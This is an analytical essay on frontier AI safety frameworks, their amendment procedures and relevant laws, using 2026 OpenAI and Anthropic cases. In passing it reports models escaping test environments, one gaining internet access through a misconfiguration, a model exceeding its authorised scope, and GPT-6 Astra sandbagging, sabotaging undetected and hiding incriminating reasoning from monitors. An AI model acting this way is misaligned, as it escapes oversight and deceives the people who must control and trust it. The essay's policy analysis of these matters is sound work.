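The day before OpenAI announced the training pause, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which carries out this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) recorded in an 18 August update to *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The framework's text doesn't show who is right. In 2023 OpenAI gave the Preparedness team duties that included running the tests, forecasting risks, sending a monthly report to the leadership and the board, and proposing changes to the framework. If OpenAI had dissolved the team under that version, it would have had to reassign those duties publicly or break its rules. The 2025 version assigns no duties to a team by that name. The Safety Advisory Group oversees the work, and OpenAI can organise everyone below it as it likes. Even if the newspaper was right, disbanding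 the team would not have broken OpenAI's current rules. Outsiders need to know whether as many qualified people were doing the work as before, and neither the report nor the denial establishes that.

### The first Critical model

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, 25 days after first raising the possibility. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. The evidence for the Critical rating looks strong under the new wording, though the old wording, which required exploits across all software, might have left more room to dispute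 it.

In the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, so the rating never forced it to stop a launch. The warning on 7 August is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI delayed the rating until it could do the company no harm, because by that date OpenAI had already accepted the embarrassment and slowed its work.

The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model, but in 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It did not do so, and staff had to judge the first Critical model without a published Critical standard. OpenAI had not promised the update, and it can fairly say that Astra arrived faster than it had foreseen. But it had also listed the lack of a Critical standard as something that would require a halt.

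OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might catch some of the rest. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. These are real improvements, but neither version of the framework sets a minimum refusal rate. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards brought Astra down two levels, from critical to medium, and we can't tell whether they would have.

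OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would behave like the models in the July incident, by giving models very hard or impossible tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging if Astra did not realise it was being tested. But Mowshowitz describes Astra as already highly aware of when it is being tested, sometimes without showing it, and a model that recognises a test may avoid the bait for that reason alone.

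When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed another problem in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI noted that it got these results mostly by instructing the model to evade its monitors, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

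Under the framework, if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards should hold up despite that ability. But this entry is in the table of research categories, under the heading "potential response", so it is unclear whether it is binding. Monitoring was one of the three protections on which OpenAI had based its August plan, along with alignment training and security. A firm rule might have delayed the release. OpenAI decided that the three together were enough. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research that help others judge that decision.

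### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began investigating three minutes later. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account.

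The monitoring worked in this incident, but the isolation failed. In August OpenAI had described network controls designed so that no single breach would give a model unauthorised access to the internet. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one wrong setting gave a model that access. OpenAI had considered its safeguards good enough to resume work, but nobody had found this flaw before the model did.

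The framework did not require this pause either, because incidents such as the model's escape from its restrictions do not trigger any of its halts. The pause was probably the widest of the year, since it included testing as well as training. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, later acknowledged that the pause had hurt OpenAI competitively.

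OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The framework fits this decision better than it fits the September pause. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, OpenAI could not release it under the framework without sufficient safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI would struggle to meet that standard with a model that exceeded its authority in tests.

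This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up a planned launch for safety reasons. A company without a framework might have done the same, because customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier despite the monitoring problem, so it was willing to accept some known weaknesses but not others.

### What became of the revision

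OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced RL run. OpenAI hoped these documents would eventually become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

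By 18 November OpenAI had taken the new approach further, at least in practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, from research to internal use to public release, with a safety review before a model can advance. OpenAI now believes it should train its most advanced models with no live internet access. It monitors all internal use of those models with tools, and IT之家 reports that a central control can stop research models from producing more output within 35 seconds.

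All of this is stricter than what OpenAI did before July, and it addresses the stage of development that the 2025 framework mostly left alone. But OpenAI set it out in a blog post, and no revised Preparedness Framework seems to have accompanied it. That leaves the 2025 text as the standard for judging a later retreat, and OpenAI could drop much of the new monitoring without contradicting that text. The November post is also vague about who decides. It says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework has the group review every release that the framework covers. The looser wording could simply reflect the larger number of decisions in the new process.

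We can't yet tell whether the revision loosened anything, because there is no new text to compare. The rival clause and the ambiguous provision on halting at the Critical level both appear to remain. OpenAI still uses the old levels. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High in AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting the second rating. That rating added few obligations, since the framework requires only High-level security controls for a model rated High in self-improvement, and a model rated Critical in cybersecurity should already have them.

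Altman and Brockman have proposed that the whole industry adopt shared capability thresholds, and that every developer prove its safeguards are adequate before passing the next one. They argue that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. Their proposal would make a careless rival raise its safeguards, whereas the 2025 clause lets OpenAI respond to such a rival by lowering its own. They want the first threshold to concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

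## Procedures for loosening a framework, in company rules and in law

OpenAI's chief executive can rewrite the Preparedness Framework after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The 2025 version specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so the leadership can also decide without the group's input. The board can reverse a decision but does not have to approve it first.

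Developers need a way to change their frameworks, because thresholds and tests go out of date. But a good procedure can make a bad change harder. It can delay the decision until after a launch, require the consent of people with no stake in the launch, and leave a public record of the reason. The safety rule itself can't provide these protections, because it stops applying as soon as the company replaces it.

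If all of a company's leaders want to loosen a rule, almost no procedure they wrote for themselves will stop them. A procedure has more effect when they are unsure or disagree, because it determines whom they must persuade and how long that will take.

### Six design choices

The right to propose changes matters more for tightening a framework than for loosening it. Executives who want to remove a rule can always find somebody to propose it. But if only executives can make proposals, a safety researcher who thinks a threshold is too high has no formal way to put the matter to the board.

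Procedures also differ in how much power they give to people other than the executives. A body that the executives only have to consult can make them explain themselves but can't stop them. A veto is much stronger, provided that its holders don't profit from the launch and the executives can't easily replace them.

A notice period is the time between publishing a change and applying it. It can be shorter than the two years Kydland and Prescott suggested. Even 30 or 60 days would let outsiders object while the company could still reconsider. If the company publishes the new text on the day it takes effect, outsiders can object only after the change has been made.

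Companies usually give some written justification for a change. Requiring them to list what the change newly allows, and to state when someone first proposed it, is more useful. A change is less likely to be a convenient exception if staff had been discussing the reason for it for a year than if the reason first came up the week before a launch.

A company can also make loosening harder than tightening. It might apply stricter rules at once but require looser ones to pass a second board vote some months after the first. Someone then has to classify each change as stricter or looser, and many revisions are both, as Anthropic's new weapons threshold was in version 3.3. The board could vote on the parts of such a revision separately, or treat the whole revision as a loosening if any part of it loosens the rules.

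The last choice is whether to ban changes while a release is pending. A strict ban would stop nearly all changes at a large developer, which almost always has another model on the way. A narrower rule would have the company judge each model by the version of the framework in force when it began testing that model. Looser rules would apply only from the next model on, but the company could still adopt stricter ones immediately. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome before the trial starts.

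### How four developers change their frameworks

The table compares the procedures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. For Google DeepMind and Microsoft, it uses their 2025 frameworks. It also includes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance that the company published in May 2026.

| Document | Who proposes or reviews a change | Who decides | When the public learns of it |
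|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it | The board, in consultation with the LTBT | By the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a designee, though the board may reverse the decision | No deadline |
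| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Any of seven listed officials or groups can propose it, and the legal department runs the process | No named decision-maker, but two boards oversee material changes | Within 30 days, with a justification for material changes |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The company reviews the framework at least once a year | No named decision-maker | No deadline |
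| Microsoft's framework | The company discusses improvements every six months | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before the company adopts them | On adoption, if the company thinks publication appropriate |

The companies have adopted few of the rules that would slow them down. None of these procedures makes loosening a framework harder than tightening it, requires notice before a change takes effect, or restricts changes while a release is pending.

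Anthropic's procedure is the strongest of the voluntary ones, because the chief executive needs the board's approval to change the policy and the company must publish the change promptly. But Anthropic promises to record what changed between versions, not why, although it usually gives reasons. The LTBT has only a right to be consulted on changes, and its power to demand outside reviews covers Risk Reports but not policy changes. Its advice may carry more weight than this suggests, since it also elects some of the company's directors.

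Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation, receives reports of breaches, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Lawrence Mulloy, at Marshall, had similar powers over the shuttle's launch constraint. Anthropic has more protection than Marshall did, because staff can report a breach to at least one executive who isn't under the officer, and a board member must be among the recipients if the complaint is about the officer. But a change that the board has approved is not a breach, so staff who dislike it can't report it as one.

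Anthropic's yearly outside compliance review covers procedure, not results, so it could catch an amendment that never went to the board but would miss a bad one that did.

The public record is uneven too. In May 2026, Anthropic's page of policy updates offered marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It offered none for version 2.1, where a comparison would have shown readers that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance. A comparison would be of little use for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0.

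OpenAI promises to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. The company can keep that promise by reviewing the text without changing it, and outsiders would not know what it had considered. On 18 August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It released Astra 16 days later, and its procedure would have let it judge Astra by the new text if it had finished the rewrite by then.

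### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Its framework duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must also follow their frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

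SB 53 therefore allows a company to materially loosen its legal framework openly, but not in secret. The 30-day deadline for explaining the change starts when the company makes it, so a developer could loosen a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and explain the change weeks later. Anthropic's own deadline is stricter than the law's.

The duty to justify a change also depends on whether the change is "material", and the developer makes that judgment first. Anthropic, for example, called its May 2025 security revision minor. A developer that took the same view of a change to its legal framework might publish no justification. The attorney general could disagree, but someone would have to notice the change first.

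New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments earlier in 2026, it closely follows California's approach to frameworks, including the duty to publish and justify material changes. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is small compared with the revenue a leading model can generate, so the main deterrent in both states is probably the publicity and the investigation.

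The European Union's Code of Practice gives regulators earlier and fuller information. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to assess its framework at least once a year and to keep a changelog explaining how and why it changed the text. It must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it, though the public may get only a summary. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European regulators can therefore object that a loosened framework no longer controls the risk, whereas under SB 53 California can mostly check only whether the company published its framework and followed it.

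Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. Audits could help with the problem of materiality if the auditors compare each version of a framework with the last one and report any changes the developer didn't mention. If they check only the current version, they could approve a company that had just loosened its rules.

### One document for the regulator and another for the public

SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its framework, but the developer chooses which document that is. OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework as its response to the Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it will use separate documents to meet legal requirements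 that go further than the policy or differ from it.

Developers have good reasons to keep the legal compliance document separate from the voluntary framework. The law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the companies do. OpenAI's compliance document covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a small fraction of the harm the Preparedness Framework addresses. The compliance document also has to cover harmful manipulation, and the laws apply to models above certain amounts of training computation, a criterion the voluntary framework doesn't use. METR (2025) has put a template for the European rules in the public domain, so a developer can draft most of a compliance document without changing its own policy.

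Separation can also encourage companies to set more ambitious safety targets. If a regulator could fine a company for missing any safety target it had published, the company would publish fewer targets and word them more vaguely. OpenAI's compliance document is already rather vague. Many of its provisions apply "as appropriate", and the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

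The drawback is that some of the best-known promises appear only in the voluntary documents. OpenAI's two documents describe its top level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework contains the rule about halting development. The compliance document lets OpenAI continue development where it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It also omits the clause on careless rivals.

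OpenAI could probably delete the halt without having to justify the change under SB 53. The state might argue otherwise, because the compliance document says the two frameworks together describe OpenAI's practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company approves releases. But a company that wanted the halt to be legally binding would have added a sentence to the compliance document repeating it.

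The compliance document also says that if OpenAI finds it has not adhered to the European code, it will carry out a plan to correct this and update the document "as appropriate". That could mean adding a missing safeguard or rewriting the text to match what the company was already doing. Anthropic made a change much like the second after its late test in 2024.

### Allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. The critics said that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only when a High rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently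 for extended periods, and that the model had not demonstrated this ability.

OpenAI's reading has limited support in the text. The phrase appears in the framework's entry on High cybersecurity capability, in the column that describes the risks. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard should be read together with the risk it addresses, but a reader who looked up the safeguards OpenAI had promised would not have found the exception there.

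Fortune noted that the models in the July attack on Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the condition OpenAI relied on in February.

This dispute also shows a limit of amendment procedures. OpenAI did not change its framework, so nobody had to review a proposal or publish a justification. It only explained how it interpreted the text, after critics complained. A procedure could cover such cases if it required the company to publish each important interpretation of a rule before relying on it. None of the procedures in the table requires this.

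After the July attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while leaving out or removing the protections it used in its released products. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment.

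According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state makes two claims: that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance. In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

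Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models did, and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

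Both claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match what SB 53 allows for a single violation. But these laws apply whichever document a company has chosen as its legal framework. If the court finds that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive, companies will be less free to ignore their voluntary frameworks. They may also respond by promising less.

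### Would a better procedure have stopped the May 2025 revision?

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, and on 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The timing was the most suspicious part of the change, so a rule about timing would have had the most effect.

A 30-day notice period would have delayed the new wording until 13 June, three weeks after the launch. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, find an interim measure that was as good, postpone the launch, or release the model and admit that it had not met the standard. A rule that each model is judged by the text in force when its testing began would have left Anthropic with the same options. That rule would also have been harder to get around than a notice period, which Anthropic could have satisfied by publishing the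 change a few weeks earlier, when it revised the policy in March.

Neither rule would probably have delayed Opus 4 for long. If Anthropic did not meet the old standard, it would have been under great pressure to find an interim measure it could call good enough. But either rule would have kept it from announcing full compliance with a standard it had just rewritten.

The other design choices would have made less difference. Anthropic did publish a reason, and it was plausible enough that a more independent body might well have accepted it. Stricter requirements for loosening the framework would have worked only if somebody had classified the footnote as a loosening, and Anthropic regarded it as a minor revision. SB 53 was not yet in force, and even if it had been, and the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could have published its justification as late as 13 June.

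### The February 2026 rewrite

The removal of the pause commitment would have been much harder to stop with procedural rules. Anthropic's staff had discussed the change for about a year, its board approved it, and the company explained its reasons at length. No launch depended on it as the release of Opus 4 had depended on the security standard. A notice period of a month or two would have let people object, but Anthropic had already heard most of the objections from its own employees and would probably have gone ahead.

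Earlier notice would still have helped outsiders who were relying on the promise in 2025. But if Anthropic had been required to publish the proposal as soon as its policy lead began pushing for it, staff might have become less willing to suggest ideas, since they would have to do so in public. A duty to publish a draft once it goes to the board would avoid most of this problem, but it would give outsiders much less warning.

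SB 53 was in force by February but probably made little difference. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in its compliance document, so the law would not have required it to publish a justification just for removing a promise from the voluntary policy.

Requiring the board to vote separately on each loosening might have had more effect. Version 3.0 removed the pause commitment, added reporting requirements, and dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research, all at once. The changelog entry is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement. The collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic needed to drop a threshold that mainly required a written account of the risks. If the directors had voted on the threshold separately, they might have kept it.

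Requiring a second vote six months later would have kept the old policy in force until late August 2026. Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold, so it might have had to decide that a later model had. In practice, this would probably have meant more reporting, since Anthropic already had the ASL-3 safeguards. The company would also have had six months of evidence about whether the pause commitment was distorting its judgement, as Karnofsky feared.

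Only a veto could have saved the pause commitment itself. With one, the LTBT could have refused the change, or agreed to it only in exchange for something firmer, such as the minimum spending on safety that Williams and Freund suggested. But the trustees might have found Karnofsky's arguments persuasive, as many critics of the old policy did, and let the change through.

### If the rule goes anyway

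Sceptics can point out that Anthropic followed its own procedure in both cases and still weakened its rules. The board approved the changes, and the company published them on time. The European governments also followed their procedure when they loosened their budget limits in 2005. Following the procedure is therefore very weak evidence that a change was good. We would learn much more if a company skipped its procedure, which is one reason to have one even if it rarely blocks anything.

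The sceptics are mostly right that a delay does little against lasting pressure. A 60-day delay can separate a decision from a launch deadline, which passes in a few weeks. But competition between AI companies has lasted for years, and a company that wants to loosen a rule because of its rivals will probably still want to after 60 days. A delay would therefore have been useful in May 2025 but much less so in February 2026.

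Making every loosening very hard would make it hard for Anthropic to correct mistakes, such as an impractical testing schedule. A long notice period for all changes would also cause delays. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the 134 days between version 3.0 and version 3.4. With a 60-day notice period for every change, it would have had to publish version 3.2 before version 3.1 took effect, and the LTBT would have waited another two months for its new powers. A notice period that applied only to loosening would have avoided that delay.

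A company that knows it can never relax a rule also has a reason not to adopt it, or to keep its best safeguards out of the framework. OpenAI left its much stricter 2026 monitoring out of its framework. We don't know whether it did so to be able to relax the monitoring later, but making frameworks harder to loosen would give every developer that motive.

A company could adopt a strict rule for a fixed period, such as a year, after which the rule would lapse unless the board renewed it. The company would risk less by trying the rule, and it could not drop the rule in the middle of a launch. A loosened rule could likewise return to its old wording after a year unless the company showed that the reason for the change still held. A similar requirement would have usefully limited Europe's repeated extensions of its pandemic clause.

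If a developer adopts only one of these measures, the best choice is probably to judge each model by the version of the framework in force when its testing began. This rule needs no new institution and leaves the company free to change its mind about future models. Outsiders can check it by comparing the date testing began, which the company would have to publish, with the date the framework changed. The company could still abuse the rule by restarting the tests under a new version, but that would be awkward to explain, especially if the model was otherwise ready to launch.

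## Does a framework that forbids only plainly foolish acts add anything?

Even a framework that is very hard to amend does little if it forbids only things the developer would never have done. For example, if every sensible manager would refuse to release a certain model, a rule against releasing it makes no difference.

Mowshowitz raised this objection to the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He wrote that "every precaution here is good business sense", and he saw no sign of OpenAI accepting worse business for the sake of safety. He reads version 3 of Anthropic's policy in much the same way, and expects Anthropic to release its models more or less regardless of its safeguards, unless a release is "obviously a really terrible idea". He bases this more on Karnofsky's defence of the change to version 3 than on the policy's text, which still contains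 some promises to delay.

Mowshowitz quotes a related complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades. As far as Yudkowsky could recall, AI companies that promise to do something expensive for safety later always break the promise when the time comes. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had promised an ethics board. If Yudkowsky is right, the only rules that survive competition are those that companies don't mind keeping. He was relying on memory, though, and wrote before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra.

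Karnofsky accepts part of the objection. He thinks a company with little interest in safety would abandon a pause commitment as soon as it clearly hurt the company, and he doesn't expect any leading developer to pause for long because of a policy like this. But he thinks the main benefit of these policies is the safety work they get companies to do.

### Putting numbers on the objection

The value that a rule adds can be written as

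added value = (chance of temptation × chance the rule changes the act × harm avoided) − cost of good acts blocked

Temptation here means the chance that the developer would do the harmful thing if it had no rule. According to the objection, that chance is zero for a plainly foolish act, so the first term is zero no matter how much harm is at stake.

The table uses invented numbers to compare a lax rule, which bars only releases that look reckless to almost everyone, with a strict rule, which bars any release without proven safeguards. The lax rule bars acts that are rarer but much worse. If the developer always followed the strict rule, it would also bar a harmless release 40 percent of the time, and each such mistake counts as a loss of 20.

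| | Lax rule | Strict rule, rarely followed | Strict rule, often followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of temptation | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance the rule changes the act | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Harm avoided | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected benefit | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Expected cost of good acts blocked | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Added value | 5 | 2.2 | 11 |

With these numbers, the strict rule is worth more than the lax one only if the developer would follow it more than about 23 percent of the time. A developer that often rewrites its strict rules might do better with a lax rule that it follows.

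But the lax rule's value depends almost entirely on the assumed 1 percent chance that the developer would otherwise do the reckless thing. If that chance is one in a thousand, the lax rule is worth 0.5, and the strict rule is worth more even if the developer follows it just 3 percent of the time. People who dismiss lax rules and people who defend them mostly disagree about how large this chance is.

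There is little direct evidence about how often a strict rule changes what a company does. Hubinger once predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and its probability had fallen to about zero by April 2026, according to Mowshowitz. By then Anthropic had removed the general promise, so we can infer from the market that the rule never forced a pause, but not what Anthropic would have done if the rule had required one.

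The formula also leaves out how other people react. A rule that changes nothing does harm if a government mistakes it for a real limit and postpones legislation.

### Would the developer have refrained anyway?

Some clauses forbid almost nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A company that keeps a system running presumably thinks the risk is justified. If it decided otherwise, it would want to shut the system down anyway, and even then the clause would not require it to.

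According to the same paper, Meta's framework clearly commits the company to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. Supplying the only model that made a catastrophic attack possible would be ruinous for Meta, so it would probably stop even without the commitment. Meta would be more tempted to continue if a rival's model already offered similar help, and the commitment doesn't cover that case.

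OpenAI has two rules for a model rated Critical in AI self-improvement, one against releasing it and one requiring a halt to development. The objection applies only to the first. Mowshowitz points out that a company with something close to a superhuman AI researcher would keep it from competitors for ordinary business reasons. A rule against releasing it therefore adds almost nothing. But the company would badly want to keep training the model, so the rule about halting development forbids something tempting. That rule's value depends on whether OpenAI would follow it, and the text leaves unclear when the halt would end.

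If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because a competitor has been careless, its rival clause requires it to keep them stronger than the competitor's and to announce the change. Mowshowitz thinks it would probably be in OpenAI's own interest to keep its precautions anyway, so the first condition may change little. The duty to announce adds more, because a company would rarely volunteer that information. Mowshowitz wanted the clause to also make OpenAI name the competitor and explain what it was doing wrong.

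The clause most likely to have changed ordinary decisions was in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. A fast-growing AI company would normally spend the money this required on chips and staff. Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the promise had disappeared by March 2025. None of the other four companies they reviewed had made one. Setting money aside would also have made it easier for Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, so the clause could have raised both the first and second factors in the formula.

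xAI also dropped a rule that would have mattered. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework came out the next month without those thresholds. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, but both removals fit Yudkowsky's view that companies keep the rules that cost them least.

### What the published ratings measure

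Several groups have graded safety frameworks or proposed ways to grade them, but none has tried to measure what a developer would have done without one.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. One is credibility, meaning whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. A very lax framework should fail on credibility. Another is feasibility, meaning how difficult the commitments are to meet. Feasibility matters because a promise nobody can keep protects no one, but a company can score well on it by promising what it already does. A framework could get an F for credibility and an A for feasibility, and readers could not tell from those grades whether it had changed any decision. The paper's sample grades are for imaginary frameworks, so it has no results for real ones.

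In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 and Cohere came last with 8. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which still had the pause commitment. The researchers gave less credit for phrases like "may consider" than for firm promises. No company scored above 50 percent on whether it would halt development if its safeguards fell short, and eight scored 25 or less.

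Those scores reflect what the documents say, and the paper acknowledges the limits of this. A company could score well for defining its thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model, so a detailed but lax framework could outscore a stricter one with less detail.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the objection in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted passages of OpenAI's framework by how strongly each one pushes people to act, from demanding or refusing something at the strong end to only allowing it at the weak end. They found that the framework requests tests for a small minority of 24 categories of AI risk and demands them for none. It also allows the chief executive to reject the safety recommendations of OpenAI's own advisory group.

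Part of this result follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues use "demand" only for something that people can't work around, and they stress that the framework is physically just a PDF file. No voluntary policy could meet that standard. They also did not systematically study how laws might affect OpenAI's use of the document. Their finding about the chief executive is more informative, because OpenAI could have written that part differently.

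Collman and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but giving their own views, question whether outsiders can tell how foolish an act must be before a framework forbids it. None of the five frameworks they reviewed includes an estimate of the total risk or the amount of risk the company would accept once its safeguards are in place. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk that would make it stop. They think that anyone who built superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster. On that view, the companies are openly trying to do something plainly foolish, and a framework that permits it fails to meet even the minimal standard of forbidding such acts.

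The most recent ratings cover much more than frameworks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The index itself, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), describes the companies' frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear decision-maker. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and failed, although its framework has one of the few exact numerical limits.

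The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the pauses that followed. The reviewers also found that public reassurances from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were a poor guide to what those companies did. That is a reason to be careful with any rating based mainly on documents.

All these assessments find that frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. They draw on many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their agreement supports the premise that many rules are easy to satisfy, but doesn't establish that such rules are useless.

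### Foolish acts under pressure

The objection assumes that a company will do what a sensible manager would do. Companies sometimes do things that almost anyone would have called foolish a few years earlier. In 1981, a rule against flying the space shuttle after one of its seals had failed completely would have seemed unnecessary, but in 1985 NASA flew it after such a failure. The experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that people can sincerely talk themselves into such decisions.

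AI companies have already made mistakes of this kind. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. A rule to run such tests only behind the safeguards already used on public products would have looked almost too obvious to write down. Two of the companies best known for safety work let this happen within months, so the chance that a company will be tempted to break even a lax rule may well be higher than 1 percent.

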